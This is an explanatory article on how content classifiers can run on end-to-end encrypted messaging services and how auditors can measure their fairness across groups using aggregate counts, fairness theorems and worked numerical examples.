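# Measuring the fairness of content classifiers on encrypted services from aggregate statistics

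## How content is classified on encrypted services, and what a fairness audit has to count

End-to-end encryption (E2EE) lets only the sender's and recipients' devices read a message. The provider, the company that runs the service, carries the message in scrambled form and has no key to unscramble it. According to *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging* (Namavari and Ristenpart, 2025), billions of people use E2EE through WhatsApp, Signal and iMessage.

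Services that can read what their users post often run content classifiers, which are programs that score how likely a message or image is to break a rule. If the score is above a threshold, the classifier flags the item, which can lead to a warning, a blocked message, a closed account or a report to the police.

Classifiers make mistakes, and those mistakes may affect some groups of people more than others. A fairness audit measures whether they do. On a service without E2EE, the provider can sample messages, pay people to judge them, and compare those judgements with the classifier's flags for each group. With E2EE, the provider can't sample messages this way, but it may still have totals over many users, such as the number of flags in one language last month, that don't expose any individual message or person. How useful these totals are depends on where the classifier runs and which numbers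 the audit needs.

### Where a classifier can still run

Scheffler and Mayer (2023), in *SoK*, reviewed more than 5,000 papers and analysed 119 designs for moderating encrypted content. They sort the designs by what they reveal. A scheme has "full client privacy" if the provider and other outsiders learn nothing new from it. It has "partial client privacy" if a designated outsider may read messages in some defined class, such as those a classifier flags, while all other messages stay confidential.

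The phone is the obvious place to check content because messages are readable there before encryption and after decryption. This is called client-side scanning. What the provider learns depends on what the app does with the result. Apple's Communication Safety feature looks for nude pictures in children's messages, and Scheffler and Mayer class it as fully private because Apple learns nothing from it. *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (Levy and Robinson, 2022) proposes a language model on a child's phone that looks for signs of grooming and encourages the child to report the conversation, so the provider learns of it only if the child agrees. In other designs, the app notifies the provider automatically, and the provider learns who sent a flagged item and usually gets a copy. Very little code separates these designs, and Scheffler and Mayer warn that a small change to the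 app can turn a private scheme into a reporting one.

Phones also limit the model's size, which reduces its accuracy. In theory, a phone and a server could run a large model together, using cryptography that hides the message from the server and the model from the phone. In 2022, Levy and Robinson judged this too resource-intensive for immediate deployment.

Matching against known images is simpler than classification. Software computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a file, and looks it up in a list of fingerprints of illegal images. A cryptographic hash changes completely if a single pixel changes, while a perceptual hash stays the same or nearly so when someone resizes or recompresses the picture, but it produces some false matches. Scheffler and Mayer reviewed the literature up to 2022 and found that exact matching practically never flagged a harmless file. Perceptual hashes did so at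 rates between one in 100 million and one in 1,000, and machine-learning classifiers between one in 100 and one in 10. Using an old, conservative estimate of 4.5 billion harmless images a day on WhatsApp, they calculate that even the best perceptual hash would produce about 135 false matches daily, and a classifier that erred once in 100 images would produce 45 million.

The place where the comparison happens decides what the provider learns:

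- If the list sits on the phone, the provider learns nothing until the app reports a match, but users can probe the list and work out how to evade it.
- If the phone sends every hash to the server, the provider can recognise any picture it already has a copy of, including a political meme. Scheffler and Mayer refuse to call this E2EE at all.
- If phone and server use a cryptographic protocol such as private set intersection, which finds the entries two lists share without disclosing the rest, the provider learns only about matches. Apple announced a system along these lines for iCloud photos in 2021 and then withdrew it.

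Matching cannot detect material that isn't already on its list. *Outside Looking In* (Kamara, Knodel and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Center for Democracy & Technology, cites research in which 84% of reported child abuse images had been received only once. The main argument for classifiers is that they can catch images nobody has seen before. This limit on matching also matters for fairness, since a matching system can only protect the groups whose material is on the list.

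Classifying accounts by metadata requires no access to messages. The provider already holds much of this data, including who writes to whom, when and how often, how large the files are, and what the profile and group pictures show. WhatsApp said in 2021 that it used this kind of evidence to ban more than 300,000 accounts a month for suspected sharing of child abuse material. The provider learns nothing new about any message, which is also the method's weakness. In Levy and Robinson's example, a new account that contacts many apparent children and is mostly rejected may belong to a groomer or a spammer, and the provider cannot tell which from metadata alone.

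When a recipient reports a message, the app sends the readable text to the provider's server, often with the surrounding messages, and a classifier or human moderator can review it there. The provider learns nothing about the content of any other messages, and because people do not report evenly, the reported messages are a skewed sample.

When a recipient reports a message, the provider needs proof that the recipient didn't make it up, because the provider never saw the original. Message franking supplies that proof. The sender's app attaches a commitment to the encrypted message. The commitment is a short string that is tied to the message's exact content but doesn't reveal it. The provider stamps the commitment with a tag that only its own secret key can produce, and forwards everything to the recipient. To report the message, the recipient sends the provider the message, the tag and the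 key that opens the commitment. The provider checks that the tag is its own and that the commitment opens to exactly this message. This prevents recipients from reporting messages that the sender never sent ("receiver binding") and senders from sending messages that the recipient can't report ("sender binding").

Facebook deployed the first version of franking. In 2018, researchers showed that a sender could build a harmless file and an abusive one that encrypted to the same ciphertext under two different keys. Facebook's system could then mistake the abusive file for a duplicate and leave it without a tag, so a report of it would fail. Kamara and colleagues note that WhatsApp and Signal did not offer franking as of 2021 because the protocol they share treats deniability as a feature, meaning that a recipient can be sure who wrote a message but cannot prove it to anyone else.

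Franking single messages also leaves out context, so a reporter can drop an earlier message to make a friendly reply look like mockery. Namavari and Ristenpart fix this by having the provider keep four counters per conversation, for the messages sent and received on each side, and certify every event with the current counts. A report then shows the true order of messages and any gaps. This matters for an audit because a moderator's verdict on a reported message is one of the few sources of truth available, and the verdict can change with the context.

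The remaining place to run the classifier is sealed hardware on the provider's own servers. *Privacy-preserving Moderation of Illegal Online Content* (Stockwell, Wake and colleagues, 2025) defines a trusted execution environment as an isolated space for computation that the hardware protects against unauthorised access. The phone would send the encrypted message there, the sealed program would read and classify it, and only the result would come out. If the hardware stays secure, the provider learns only the result, but Scheffler and Mayer warn that many known attacks on such hardware extract the encryption keys outright. The hardware can also attest which program it is running, but in all but one of the designs that mentioned this, only the provider could check the attestation, not the user.

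### The dispute over client-side scanning

Most of these options are uncontroversial in principle, but client-side scanning is disputed. People disagree about what E2EE means and about whether anyone can limit a scanner to its original purpose.

Fourteen cryptographers and security researchers argue against scanning on users' devices in *Bugs in our Pockets* (Abelson, Anderson et al., 2021). They grant that messages still travel encrypted, but say this is moot if software has already searched them. They call scanning on every device a distributed form of bulk interception and want the law to treat it like wiretapping. They argue that, unlike antivirus software, it works against the device's owner. Their most practical objection is that only a policy decision stops a list of abuse images from growing to include other material that a government dislikes, and that a software update could let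 an image scanner read text. Users also cannot see what the scanner is looking for, and the added code gives attackers another way in.

Levy and Robinson, by contrast, found no reason why client-side scanning could not be safe in many situations. When they wrote, they were technical directors in British intelligence, Levy at the National Cyber Security Centre and Robinson at GCHQ, but they say their paper is not government policy. To prevent scope creep, they propose that child protection charities agree on one list of images, publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the whole list, make every lookup fail if the list has changed, and let outside auditors inspect the contents. Human checks already offer some protection against false accusations, they argue, because usually a moderator at the company looks first, then the American clearinghouse for such reports, then the national police. They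 worry less than others about evasion, because a child who is being groomed has no reason to disable the detector. They also reject the strict definition of E2EE as academic, saying that real services are compromises. They cite a survey of 9,410 adults in eight European countries in which over 75% rated detecting child abuse as at least as important as personal privacy.

The survey measures what people want, not how a scanner affects confidentiality. The human checks protect people from the police better than they protect their privacy, because a moderator has to look at a harmless photograph to clear it. Auditing the list works only for matching. A classifier has no list to inspect, and an auditor cannot tell from its training data what it will flag next. However, much of the case against scanning concerns disclosure, and is weaker where the result never leaves the phone. Kamara and colleagues,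 who are strict about E2EE, accept that a classifier of this kind may leave the guarantees intact. Scheffler and Mayer take a middle position. They consider partial client privacy a coherent idea but a big departure from ordinary E2EE, and they do not think that systems that disclose content are trustworthy enough to deploy. EU negotiators have for now left encrypted content out of their planned scanning law, according to the news digest *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026).

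Under the strict definition of full client privacy, the provider must learn nothing new. Any statistic that phones send to the provider about their own classifier violates this definition, even if it is a sum over a million people. Such a sum reveals much less than a copy of a flagged photograph, but it still gives the provider new information about private messages. Someone who rejects client-side scanning on principle can therefore consistently reject the audit totals too.

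### What an audit has to count

An audit needs three facts about each item: the group it belongs to, the classifier's output, and the ground truth, which is a judgement, taken as correct, of whether the item breaks the rule. On an encrypted service, the output is on the user's phone if the classifier runs there. The provider may not know the group, and users may have good reasons not to reveal it. Most messages have no ground truth because nobody has judged them.

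An audit also has to define which group a message belongs to. If a man insults a disabled woman in Turkish, the message could be counted under men (the sender), women or disabled people (the target), Turkish-language messages, or the recipient's group. For an image, the relevant group may be that of the person depicted, because classifiers for abuse material estimate age from faces and bodies and could do so less accurately for some people than for others.

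The right grouping depends on the type of error. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lost in Moderation* that wrong flags silence speakers, such as those who use African-American English, while misses leave people under attack unprotected. So an audit of wrong flags should usually group by sender or language, and an audit of misses by target or recipient. The same classifier can look fair under one grouping but not another. Language is the easiest grouping to obtain because a phone can detect it from the text.

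Once the three facts are in hand, every item falls into one of four cells. It is a true positive (TP) if it breaks the rule and the classifier flags it, a false negative (FN) if it breaks the rule and gets through, a false positive (FP) if it is harmless and the classifier flags it anyway, and a true negative (TN) if it is harmless and gets through. Here are invented counts for two groups of senders on one service:

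| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All messages | 1,000,000 | 200,000 |
| Violating and flagged (TP) | 8,000 | 3,200 |
| Violating and missed (FN) | 2,000 | 800 |
| Harmless but flagged (FP) | 2,000 | 800 |
| Harmless and not flagged (TN) | 988,000 | 195,200 |

Group A thus has 10,000 violating messages and 10,000 flags, and group B has 4,000 of each. The standard rates are ratios of these cells:

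| Rate | What it is | Formula | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of the group's items that break the rule | (TP + FN) / all | 1% | 2% |
| Flag rate | Share of all items that the classifier flags | (TP + FP) / all | 1% | 2% |
| Recall | Share of rule-breaking items that the classifier flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 80% | 80% |
| False negative rate | One minus recall | FN / (TP + FN) | 20% | 20% |
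| False positive rate (FPR) | Share of harmless items that the classifier flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 0.202% | 0.408% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that do break the rule | TP / (TP + FP) | 80% | 80% |

The error rates here are lower than the 1% to 10% false-positive rates that Scheffler and Mayer found for machine-learning classifiers, but the arithmetic is the same.

The classifier fails demographic parity, which requires equal flag rates across groups, because it flags 1% of messages from group A and 2% from group B. But group B's messages also break the rule twice as often, so a perfect classifier would fail this test too. The classifier also fails equalized odds, which requires equal recall and equal false positive rates across groups. Its recall is equal, but it flags one in 495 harmless messages from group A and one in 245 from group B, so a harmless message from group B is about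 twice as likely to be flagged.

Precision, however, is the same in both groups. Four in every five flagged messages in each group are real violations, so a moderator who opened them might well conclude that the classifier is fair. Both conclusions follow from the same counts. When base rates differ, an imperfect classifier generally cannot satisfy all the fairness measures at once.

Calibration within groups is a related measure that uses the score itself. It requires that, in every group, a fraction *s* of the items scored *s* break the rule. For example, 80% of messages scored 0.8 should be violations in group A and also in group B. Calibration can't be checked from the four cells, because they record only which side of the threshold each score fell on, so phones would have to count items in score bands.

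The measures also differ in how much ground truth they need, which matters a great deal on an encrypted service. Flag rates need none, so phones could supply the totals for demographic parity on their own if each one had a record of its user's group. Precision needs labels only for the flagged messages, of which there are 14,000 in the example. Recall also depends on the violating messages that the classifier missed. In the example, there are 2,800 of these among the 1,186,000 unflagged messages, about one in 424, and nothing marks them as violating.

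### Why unequal errors are likely

Around 2019 and 2020, Maarten Sap and co-authors reported that hate-speech models misclassified African-American English, whose surface features correlated more strongly with hate-speech labels than those of what they called white-aligned English. Other researchers found that models flagged harmless sentences for containing a word such as "woman". They traced some of the problems to odd training data, including a dataset in which a single author had written 90% of the racist tweets.

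That work concerned models that researchers could download and inspect. Hartmann and colleagues tested whether companies selling moderation as a service had fixed the problems. Between March and August 2024 they sent about five million queries to five services, one each from OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, plus Perspective, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The test items came from four English datasets, each with equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts, and covered eight groups: Asian, Black, disabled, female, Jewish, Latinx, LGBTQIA+ and Muslim people. These are mostly the people the texts are about, not necessarily the people who wrote them.

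Overall error rates already varied greatly. Civil Comments contains longer, openly worded comments, while the Social Bias Inference Corpus concentrates on implied hate and stereotypes.

| Service | FPR, Civil Comments | Missed hate, Civil Comments | FPR, Social Bias corpus | Missed hate, Social Bias corpus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 12.9% | 25.1% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 50.3% | 22.4% |
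| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 32% | 42% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 9% | 53.4% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 21.8% | 55% |

Google's service missed almost no open hate because it flagged most things. Every service missed more of the implied kind. (Since half of each dataset is hateful, nobody should read a precision figure off these tests and expect it to hold on a messaging service where violations are rare.)

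The gaps between groups were just as large. On ToxiGen, a partly machine-written dataset of implied hate, Google's service flagged 385 of 400 texts about Jewish people. Only 200 of the 400 were hateful, so the service flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless ones. Hartmann and colleagues also computed a version of AUC, which measures how reliably a classifier scores hateful texts above harmless ones, regardless of the flagging threshold. An AUC of 50% is no better than chance. On ToxiGen, Microsoft's service reached 71% for texts about women and 49% for texts about LGBTQIA+ people.

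A gap in error rates does not by itself prove that a classifier treats a group worse, because the texts about that group may contain more borderline cases. The researchers therefore took sentences and swapped only the identity word, using 34 pairs of terms. Most minority terms raised the hate score. The word "gay" raised it by 0.24 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Latinx terms mostly scored slightly lower than "white", which is consistent with the services' tendency to miss hate against Latinx and Asian people.

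A third experiment masked words one at a time to see which ones drove the mistakes, and again they were identity words. The services rely on these words, so they over-flag neutral descriptions, replies to hate and reclaimed slurs, and they miss hate that names no group. Training data is the likely cause. In HateXplain, another of the four datasets, 85% of the sentences with a neutral term for a minority carried a hate label, and a model trained on data like that will learn to treat the term itself as a sign of hate.

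The reliability of these figures depends on the labels. Two of the researchers read about 2,000 of the errors and, depending on the service, judged 2% to 13% of the supposed false positives to be hateful and 7% to 12% of the supposed misses to be harmless. These labeling errors are too few to account for a false positive rate above 90%, but easily large enough to obscure a gap of a few percentage points. The tests covered only English text, and the services may have changed since 2024.

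None of this was measured on a phone. A classifier small enough to run there has less capacity to tell a reclaimed slur from an insult, so there is little reason to expect it to do better. Kamara and colleagues note that many people in poorer countries use WhatsApp on basic or low-end devices, whose processing power, storage and battery life limit what a scanner can do. If a provider shipped a smaller model to cheaper phones, poorer users would get a different error rate, whatever language they wrote in.

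## What the fairness theorems rule out and what they let an auditor work out

The classifier in the running example has the same precision and recall in both groups, but it flags harmless messages from group B about twice as often as those from group A. This follows from the groups' different base rates, using a formula from Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017).

Suppose a group sends N messages and a share p of them break the rule. The classifier catches a fraction of those pN messages equal to its recall, so it makes pN × recall correct flags. At a precision of 80%, every four correct flags come with one wrong flag. In general, each correct flag comes with (1 − precision) / precision wrong ones. Multiply the two to get the number of wrong flags, then divide by the group's (1 − p)N harmless messages. N cancels, which leaves:

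FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall

For group A this is (0.01 / 0.99) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8, or 0.202%. For group B it is (0.02 / 0.98) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.8, or 0.408%. Only the first factor, the odds that a message breaks the rule, differs between the groups, and tuning the classifier doesn't change it.

To lower group B's false positive rate to 0.202%, the provider must also change the group's precision or recall. It could keep recall at 80% and raise precision to 89%, which would avoid about 400 wrong flags in group B but would require a classifier that works better on group B than on group A. With its current classifier, it could raise group B's threshold and accept lower recall. If precision stayed at 80%, recall would have to fall to about 40%, and the classifier would miss half of the violations it now catches in group B.

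Chouldechova worked this out for a dispute about COMPAS, a program that American courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that the program's precision was the same for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were correct. In these data 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, which are odds of 1.04 and 0.64. With equal precision and equal recall, the false positive rate would therefore be 1.6 times as high for black defendants. Recall was also higher for them, which widened the gap.

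### The theorem for scores

Chouldechova's formula covers yes-or-no flags. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for the scores behind the flags. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups, which the last section introduced.
- Balance for the negative class: harmless items have the same average score in both groups.
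- Balance for the positive class: rule-breaking items have the same average score in both groups.

The two balance conditions are the counterpart of equalized odds for scores. Kleinberg and colleagues showed that calibration and both balance conditions can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof is short. Call the average score of a group's harmless messages x and the average score of its violating messages y. If the scores are calibrated, 100 messages with a score of 0.8 have scores that add up to 80, and 80 of them break the rule. The same holds at every score, so the scores of the whole group add up to its number of violations. Dividing by the size of the group gives (1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to:

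x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y)

For each group this is a straight line on a graph of x against y. Both lines pass through the point x = 0, y = 1, where every harmless message scores 0 and every violation scores 1. If the base rates differ, the lines have different slopes and meet only there. The balance conditions require both groups to be at the same point, so all three conditions can hold only if prediction is perfect. If the base rates are equal, the lines coincide, and even a useless score that gives every message the base rate meets all three conditions.

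The proof does not depend on how the scores were produced, so the same limit would apply to a panel of human moderators who assigned probabilities.

Demographic parity conflicts with the other measures too. A group's average calibrated score equals its base rate, so groups with different base rates can't have equal average scores. Equalized odds requires equal recall and FPR across groups, but a group's flag rate is p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is its base rate. Groups with different base rates therefore have different flag rates, unless the classifier flags harmless and violating messages equally often. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) cites earlier work by Barocas and co-authors for the general result that any two of demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration are incompatible when base rates differ. Its own theorem covers every finite checklist of criteria.

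### Equalising one kind of error

Since calibration rules out equalized odds, a natural compromise is to keep calibration and equalise only the most harmful type of error. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) showed that a calibrated classifier may be able to equalise one "cost", meaning any weighted sum of the average score of harmless items and the amount by which the average score of violating items falls short of 1. If base rates differ, only a perfect classifier can equalise two different weighted sums while staying calibrated.

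They also showed how to achieve the one possible equality, which is between the groups' costs. The provider picks some messages at random from the group with the lower cost and replaces their scores with that group's base rate. The scores stay calibrated because, in a group with a 1% base rate, 1% of a random selection breaks the rule. The scores also become less informative, which raises the group's cost until it matches the other group's.

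Suppose the average violating message scores 70% in both groups of the running example. By the line equation, the average harmless message scores 0.30% in group A and 0.61% in group B. To make these equal, the provider would have to replace the scores of a random 44% of group A's messages with 1%. No sensible threshold would flag a message with that score, so 44% of the abuse in group A would get through. The average score of a violating message in group A would fall from 70% to 39%, and group B would be no better off.

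Pleiss and colleagues call their own method unsatisfactory because it equalises the groups by making the classifier worse for one of them, and because it selects the affected people at random. A better method might spread the extra errors more evenly within that group, but no calibrated method can avoid them if nobody can improve the classifier for the other group.

Sometimes even withholding fails. The least informative calibrated score for group A gives every message 1%, so the average score for its harmless messages can't exceed 1%. If violating messages in group B averaged less than 0.51, its harmless messages would average more than 1%, and withholding in group A couldn't raise its average enough to match. Pleiss and colleagues found this in the COMPAS data when they tried to equalise false positives. In an income-prediction dataset, they could equalise false negatives between women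 and men, but the gap in false positives grew. They advise choosing either calibration or equal error rates, and working to improve the data for the group that the classifier serves worse.

An auditor should ask for each group's rates as well as the gaps between them, because a provider can reach a gap of zero either by improving the classifier for one group or by making it worse for the other.

### Calculating missing figures and testing published ones

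The theorems limit which measures can be equal across groups at the same time, but they don't limit which measures an auditor can calculate. The table in the last section gives all six rates for both groups, although no realistic classifier could equalise them all. On an encrypted service, several of these rates are hard to obtain because ground truth is missing, a problem unrelated to the theorems. A provider can fairly cite the theorems against a demand that every gap be zero, but not as a reason to withhold the figures.

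The fairness theorems change how to read an audit. If base rates differ between groups, an auditor who calculates enough measures will always find one that is unequal, so the auditor has to decide beforehand which inequality matters. *What Should We Do when Our Ideas of Fairness Conflict?*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, reports that some researchers relax the definitions until a solution exists, while others rank one measure above another.

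The same algebra that produces the conflict is useful to an auditor. The four cells, taken as shares of a group's messages, add up to 100%, so three numbers are enough to describe them. Base rate, precision and recall are one such set. More generally, any three of the four quantities in Chouldechova's formula fix the fourth:

| Missing figure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| FPR | [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × recall |
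| Recall | FPR × [(1 − p) / p] × [precision / (1 − precision)] |
| Odds of a violation, p / (1 − p) | (FPR / recall) × [precision / (1 − precision)] |
| Precision | p × recall / [p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR] |

(The second and third rows fail if the classifier makes no false positives at all, because they then divide by zero. The third also fails if recall is zero.)

If a provider publishes a precision of 80%, a recall of 80% and an FPR of 0.408% for group B, readers can calculate that 2% of group B's messages break the rule, even if the provider left that figure out of the table. The provider may not have meant to disclose it, and a figure for how often the speakers of one language send abuse is politically sensitive.

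Rounding makes the auditor's estimate of the base rate less precise. Suppose the provider reports group A's precision and recall as 80% each and its FPR as 0.2%. The true FPR could be anywhere from 0.15% to 0.25%, and the base rate could be from 0.7% to 1.3%. If the provider rounded the FPR to a whole percentage, it would report 0%, and the auditor could only put an upper limit on the base rate.

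When violations are rare, an auditor can estimate a group's FPR from its flag rate and precision, without knowing the exact base rate. The estimate is flag rate × (1 − precision), which is the share of all the group's messages that are wrongly flagged. This is very close to the FPR because almost all messages are harmless. In the running example, it gives 0.2% for group A and 0.4% for group B, against true values of 0.202% and 0.408%. Recall can't be estimated this way because it depends directly on the number of violations.

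If a provider publishes all four quantities, the auditor can test whether they are consistent. Suppose it reports a base rate of 2%, precision of 90%, recall of 80% and an FPR of 0.4%. The first three imply an FPR of 0.18%. Rounding in those three figures could raise it to at most 0.24%, but a reported 0.4% means at least 0.35% before rounding, so either at least one figure is wrong or they don't all describe the same messages.

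Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, turned this idea into a general test. Given the number of violating and harmless items in a test set, a computer searches for whole numbers of true positives and true negatives that reproduce every published score within its rounding error. Trying every pair works up to about 10,000 items. For larger sets, their method tries only each possible number of true positives and calculates the matching numbers of true negatives from the formula for each score. It handles 20 common scores. Because it involves no statistical inference, it raises no false alarms. If no pair fits, either the scores or the description of the test set must be wrong. In earlier work on software that traces blood vessels in retinal images, they applied a test of this kind to more than 100 papers and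 found that most ranked algorithms by figures that weren't comparable.

The test depends on the description as much as on the scores, and *mlscorecheck* (2023), which presents the software for the test, lists the description as a required input, including how the results were averaged. Averaging matters because Chouldechova's formula holds for pooled counts but generally fails for averages of rates. In the running example, the FPR for both groups together is 0.236%, but the simple average of the two groups' rates is 0.305%. A provider that averaged its rates over countries or months could therefore fail the test even if it reported its numbers honestly. If it added random noise to its totals to protect privacy, the auditor would also have to widen the tolerance.

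Passing the test does little to show that the rates are accurate. If moderators wrongly marked half of the false positives as violations, all the rates would change together and still fit the formula.

### How serious the conflict is in practice

Kleinberg and colleagues also give an approximate version of their theorem, which matters because nobody needs rates to match exactly. If all three conditions hold to within a small tolerance ε, then either the base rates must be equal or the prediction must be perfect, to within roughly the square root of ε. For a tolerance of 1%, the base rates must be within about 10 percentage points of each other, or the score must be about 90% of the way to perfect.

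*The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) measures how much room that leaves. It counts the combinations of FPR, false negative rate and precision that satisfy Chouldechova's formula in both groups if the groups may differ a little on each. On a grid with steps of one percentage point, there were 3,640 combinations when the rates had to match exactly, all of them for groups with equal base rates. Allowing gaps of up to 10 points raised the number to 199,314. With gaps of up to 5 points, there were still many solutions for groups whose base rates differed by as much as 20 points.

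They then searched five real datasets, on subjects such as school exams and loan defaults, for selections of people that met all three constraints at a precision of 70%, and found them for 29 of 32 combinations of outcome and group. Hsu, Nandy and Mazumder (2022), in *Pushing the limits of fairness impossibility*, had already built a method that adjusts an existing classifier's output to come as close as possible to demographic parity, equalized odds and equal precision at once. They reported that it improved all three with little loss of performance.

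These results show that the exact theorem is a poor guide to what is achievable when outcomes are common, but they don't carry over well to messaging. Bell and colleagues knew the true outcomes when they searched for their selections, so they showed that a fair selection exists, but not how to find a classifier that makes it. They also found the most solutions where base rates were near 50% and fewer where they were low. In one case where their search failed, 4% of girls and 11% of boys had the outcome.

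The tolerance is a bigger problem. Suppose precision and recall are both 80% in group A, and group B may differ by up to 5 percentage points on either. Group B's false positive rate could then be anywhere from 0.27% to 0.58%, against 0.20% in group A. The provider could flag group B's harmless messages nearly three times as often and still pass on all three measures. Rounded to the nearest percentage point, all of these false positive rates become 0% or 1%.

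Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, replace the yes-or-no theorem with an equation. It applies to scores that are calibrated over both groups together, though not necessarily within each:

miscalibration between groups + imbalance between groups = mean squared error × difference in group share

The terms on the left are weighted sums of the gaps in calibration and in average scores. The mean squared error is the average squared distance between the score and the truth (1 for a violation, 0 for a harmless message). The last term is the share of violating messages that come from one group, minus that group's share of harmless messages. Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". If this budget is above zero, some unfairness must exist, and the equation gives the amount.

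The version for plain flags applies to the running example. Group B sends 28.6% of the violating messages and 16.5% of the harmless ones, a difference of 12 percentage points. The mean squared error is 0.0042, so the budget is about 0.0005. Precision and recall are equal across the groups, so they account for none of it. The FPR gap accounts for 44%. The remaining 56% comes from the difference in the share of unflagged messages that break the rule, which is 0.202% in group A and 0.408% in group B. The six standard rates don't include this share.

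A change that doesn't affect accuracy can only move unfairness from one entry to another, while a more accurate score reduces the total. This explains why Bell and colleagues found more room for fair classifiers at higher precision. When Elzayn and Goldin applied standard fairness software to the COMPAS data, it mostly reduced one kind of unfairness by increasing another, and made the total larger. But a small total doesn't prove fairness, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

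Another reply, from *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026), is that the theorems treat base rates as fixed, although people may change their behaviour in response to a classifier. That is plausible on a messaging service, where users who keep getting flagged may stop, change their spelling or move to another app. Such changes matter to anyone who designs a classifier or compares one year with the next. An auditor studying a single month can ignore them, because the arithmetic holds for whatever people sent that month.

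### Unequal error rates from equal treatment

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018), Corbett-Davies and Goel make a more basic objection, that error rates are the wrong thing to compare. They argue that a fair system treats equally risky people alike, which means using the most accurate scores available and one threshold for everyone. Such a system will usually produce unequal error rates, because they depend on how risk is spread within each group as well as on how the system treats people at the threshold. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

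In an invented case, two new groups each send 100,000 messages, the scores are perfectly calibrated, and the classifier flags every message that scores above 0.5.

| | Group C | Group D |
|---|---|---|
| Messages scored 0.9 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Messages scored 0.6 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Messages scored 0 | 98,900 | 98,900 |
| Violating messages | 960 | 690 |
| Wrong flags | 140 | 410 |
| Precision | 87% | 63% |
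| FPR | 0.14% | 0.41% |

The classifier treats any two messages with the same score identically, yet group D's false positive rate is almost three times as high as group C's. Group D has a lower base rate but sends more borderline messages, which raises its false positive rate. Precision is also unequal, so an auditor can't avoid the problem by measuring precision instead.

On this view the theorems are much less troubling. Corbett-Davies and Goel see them mainly as conflicts between criteria that were already flawed. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) likewise argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. Forcing rates to match across groups can also backfire. In one simulation in *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019), a constraint meant to equalise precision lowered it in both groups.

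The argument is statistically sound, but it takes the scores as given. Group D's messages may be borderline, or the classifier may score them as borderline only because it can't interpret group D's dialect. The table would be the same in both cases. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that calibrated scores can discriminate, and give the example of a bank that judges applicants by neighbourhood and ignores their income. Its scores can be correct on average for each neighbourhood while creditworthy people in poor areas get no loans. A classifier that responds to the word "gay" and ignores the rest of the sentence could be calibrated in the same way. Hartmann and colleagues' word-swapping experiment would detect such a classifier.

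An auditor could learn a little from totals if phones counted messages by score band and someone had labels for a sample from each band. The auditor could then compare how often messages just above the threshold break the rule in each group. In the table, 60% of the messages scored 0.6 break the rule in both groups, as one would expect from a common standard. If the figure were 60% in one group and 30% in the other, the provider would be flagging the second group on weaker evidence. The auditor still can't use this comparison to detect a classifier that ignores useful information about one group.

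### When violations are extremely rare

On a messaging service the base rate may be far below 1%, and the conflict between the fairness measures then almost disappears when measured in percentage points. With a tolerance of 1%, the approximate theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues rules nothing out if both base rates are below 10%, because they are then within 10 points of each other. Elzayn and Goldin's budget also shrinks, because a calibrated score's mean squared error can't exceed the overall base rate.

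A classifier can have nearly equal precision, recall and FPR across groups and still be useless. Suppose one message in a million breaks the rule in group A and two in a million in group B, and a classifier has a recall of 80% and an FPR of 1% in both groups, which is the better end of the range that Scheffler and Mayer found for machine learning. Its precision is then one in 12,500 for group A and one in 6,250 for group B. These differ by less than a hundredth of a percentage point, so the classifier passes any ordinary test of equal precision, recall and FPR, even though more than 99.9% of its flags are wrong.

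The ratio between the groups' FPRs can stay large even when both rates are tiny. If the classifier instead has a precision and recall of 80% in both groups, with the same base rates, it wrongly flags about 200 of every billion harmless messages from group A and 400 of every billion from group B. The ratio is still two to one, as it was with base rates of 1% and 2%. When violations are rare, their odds are almost the same as their base rate, so with equal precision and recall the ratio of the FPRs is almost equal to the ratio of the base rates, however small they are.

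Some researchers already measure unfairness as a ratio. *No-Free-Fairness* (2026) studies the ratio between groups' error rates instead of the more common absolute difference. *Turning the Tables* (2022), a benchmark for detecting bank fraud, which is also rare, divides the lowest group false positive rate by the highest. In the running example, that gives 0.495, where 1 would mean equal rates. The ratio also depends on whether it compares errors or successes. Recall of 99% in one group and 98% in another looks almost equal, but the classifier misses twice the share of violations in the second group.

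With ratios, an auditor can also use Chouldechova's formula to break down a gap in FPRs. The ratio of two groups' FPRs is the product of their ratios for the odds of a violation, wrong flags per correct flag, and recall. If the FPR is six times as high in one language as in another and the odds of a violation are twice as high, differences in precision and recall account for the remaining factor of three. That factor could reflect a classifier that works poorly in one of the languages.

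Whether the factor of two is acceptable is a separate question. People in group B who never break a rule face twice the risk of a wrong flag, even though their messages are no different from anyone else's. The provider could reduce that risk by raising the threshold for group B, but it would then miss more of the abuse that group B sends, and some of the victims might also belong to group B.

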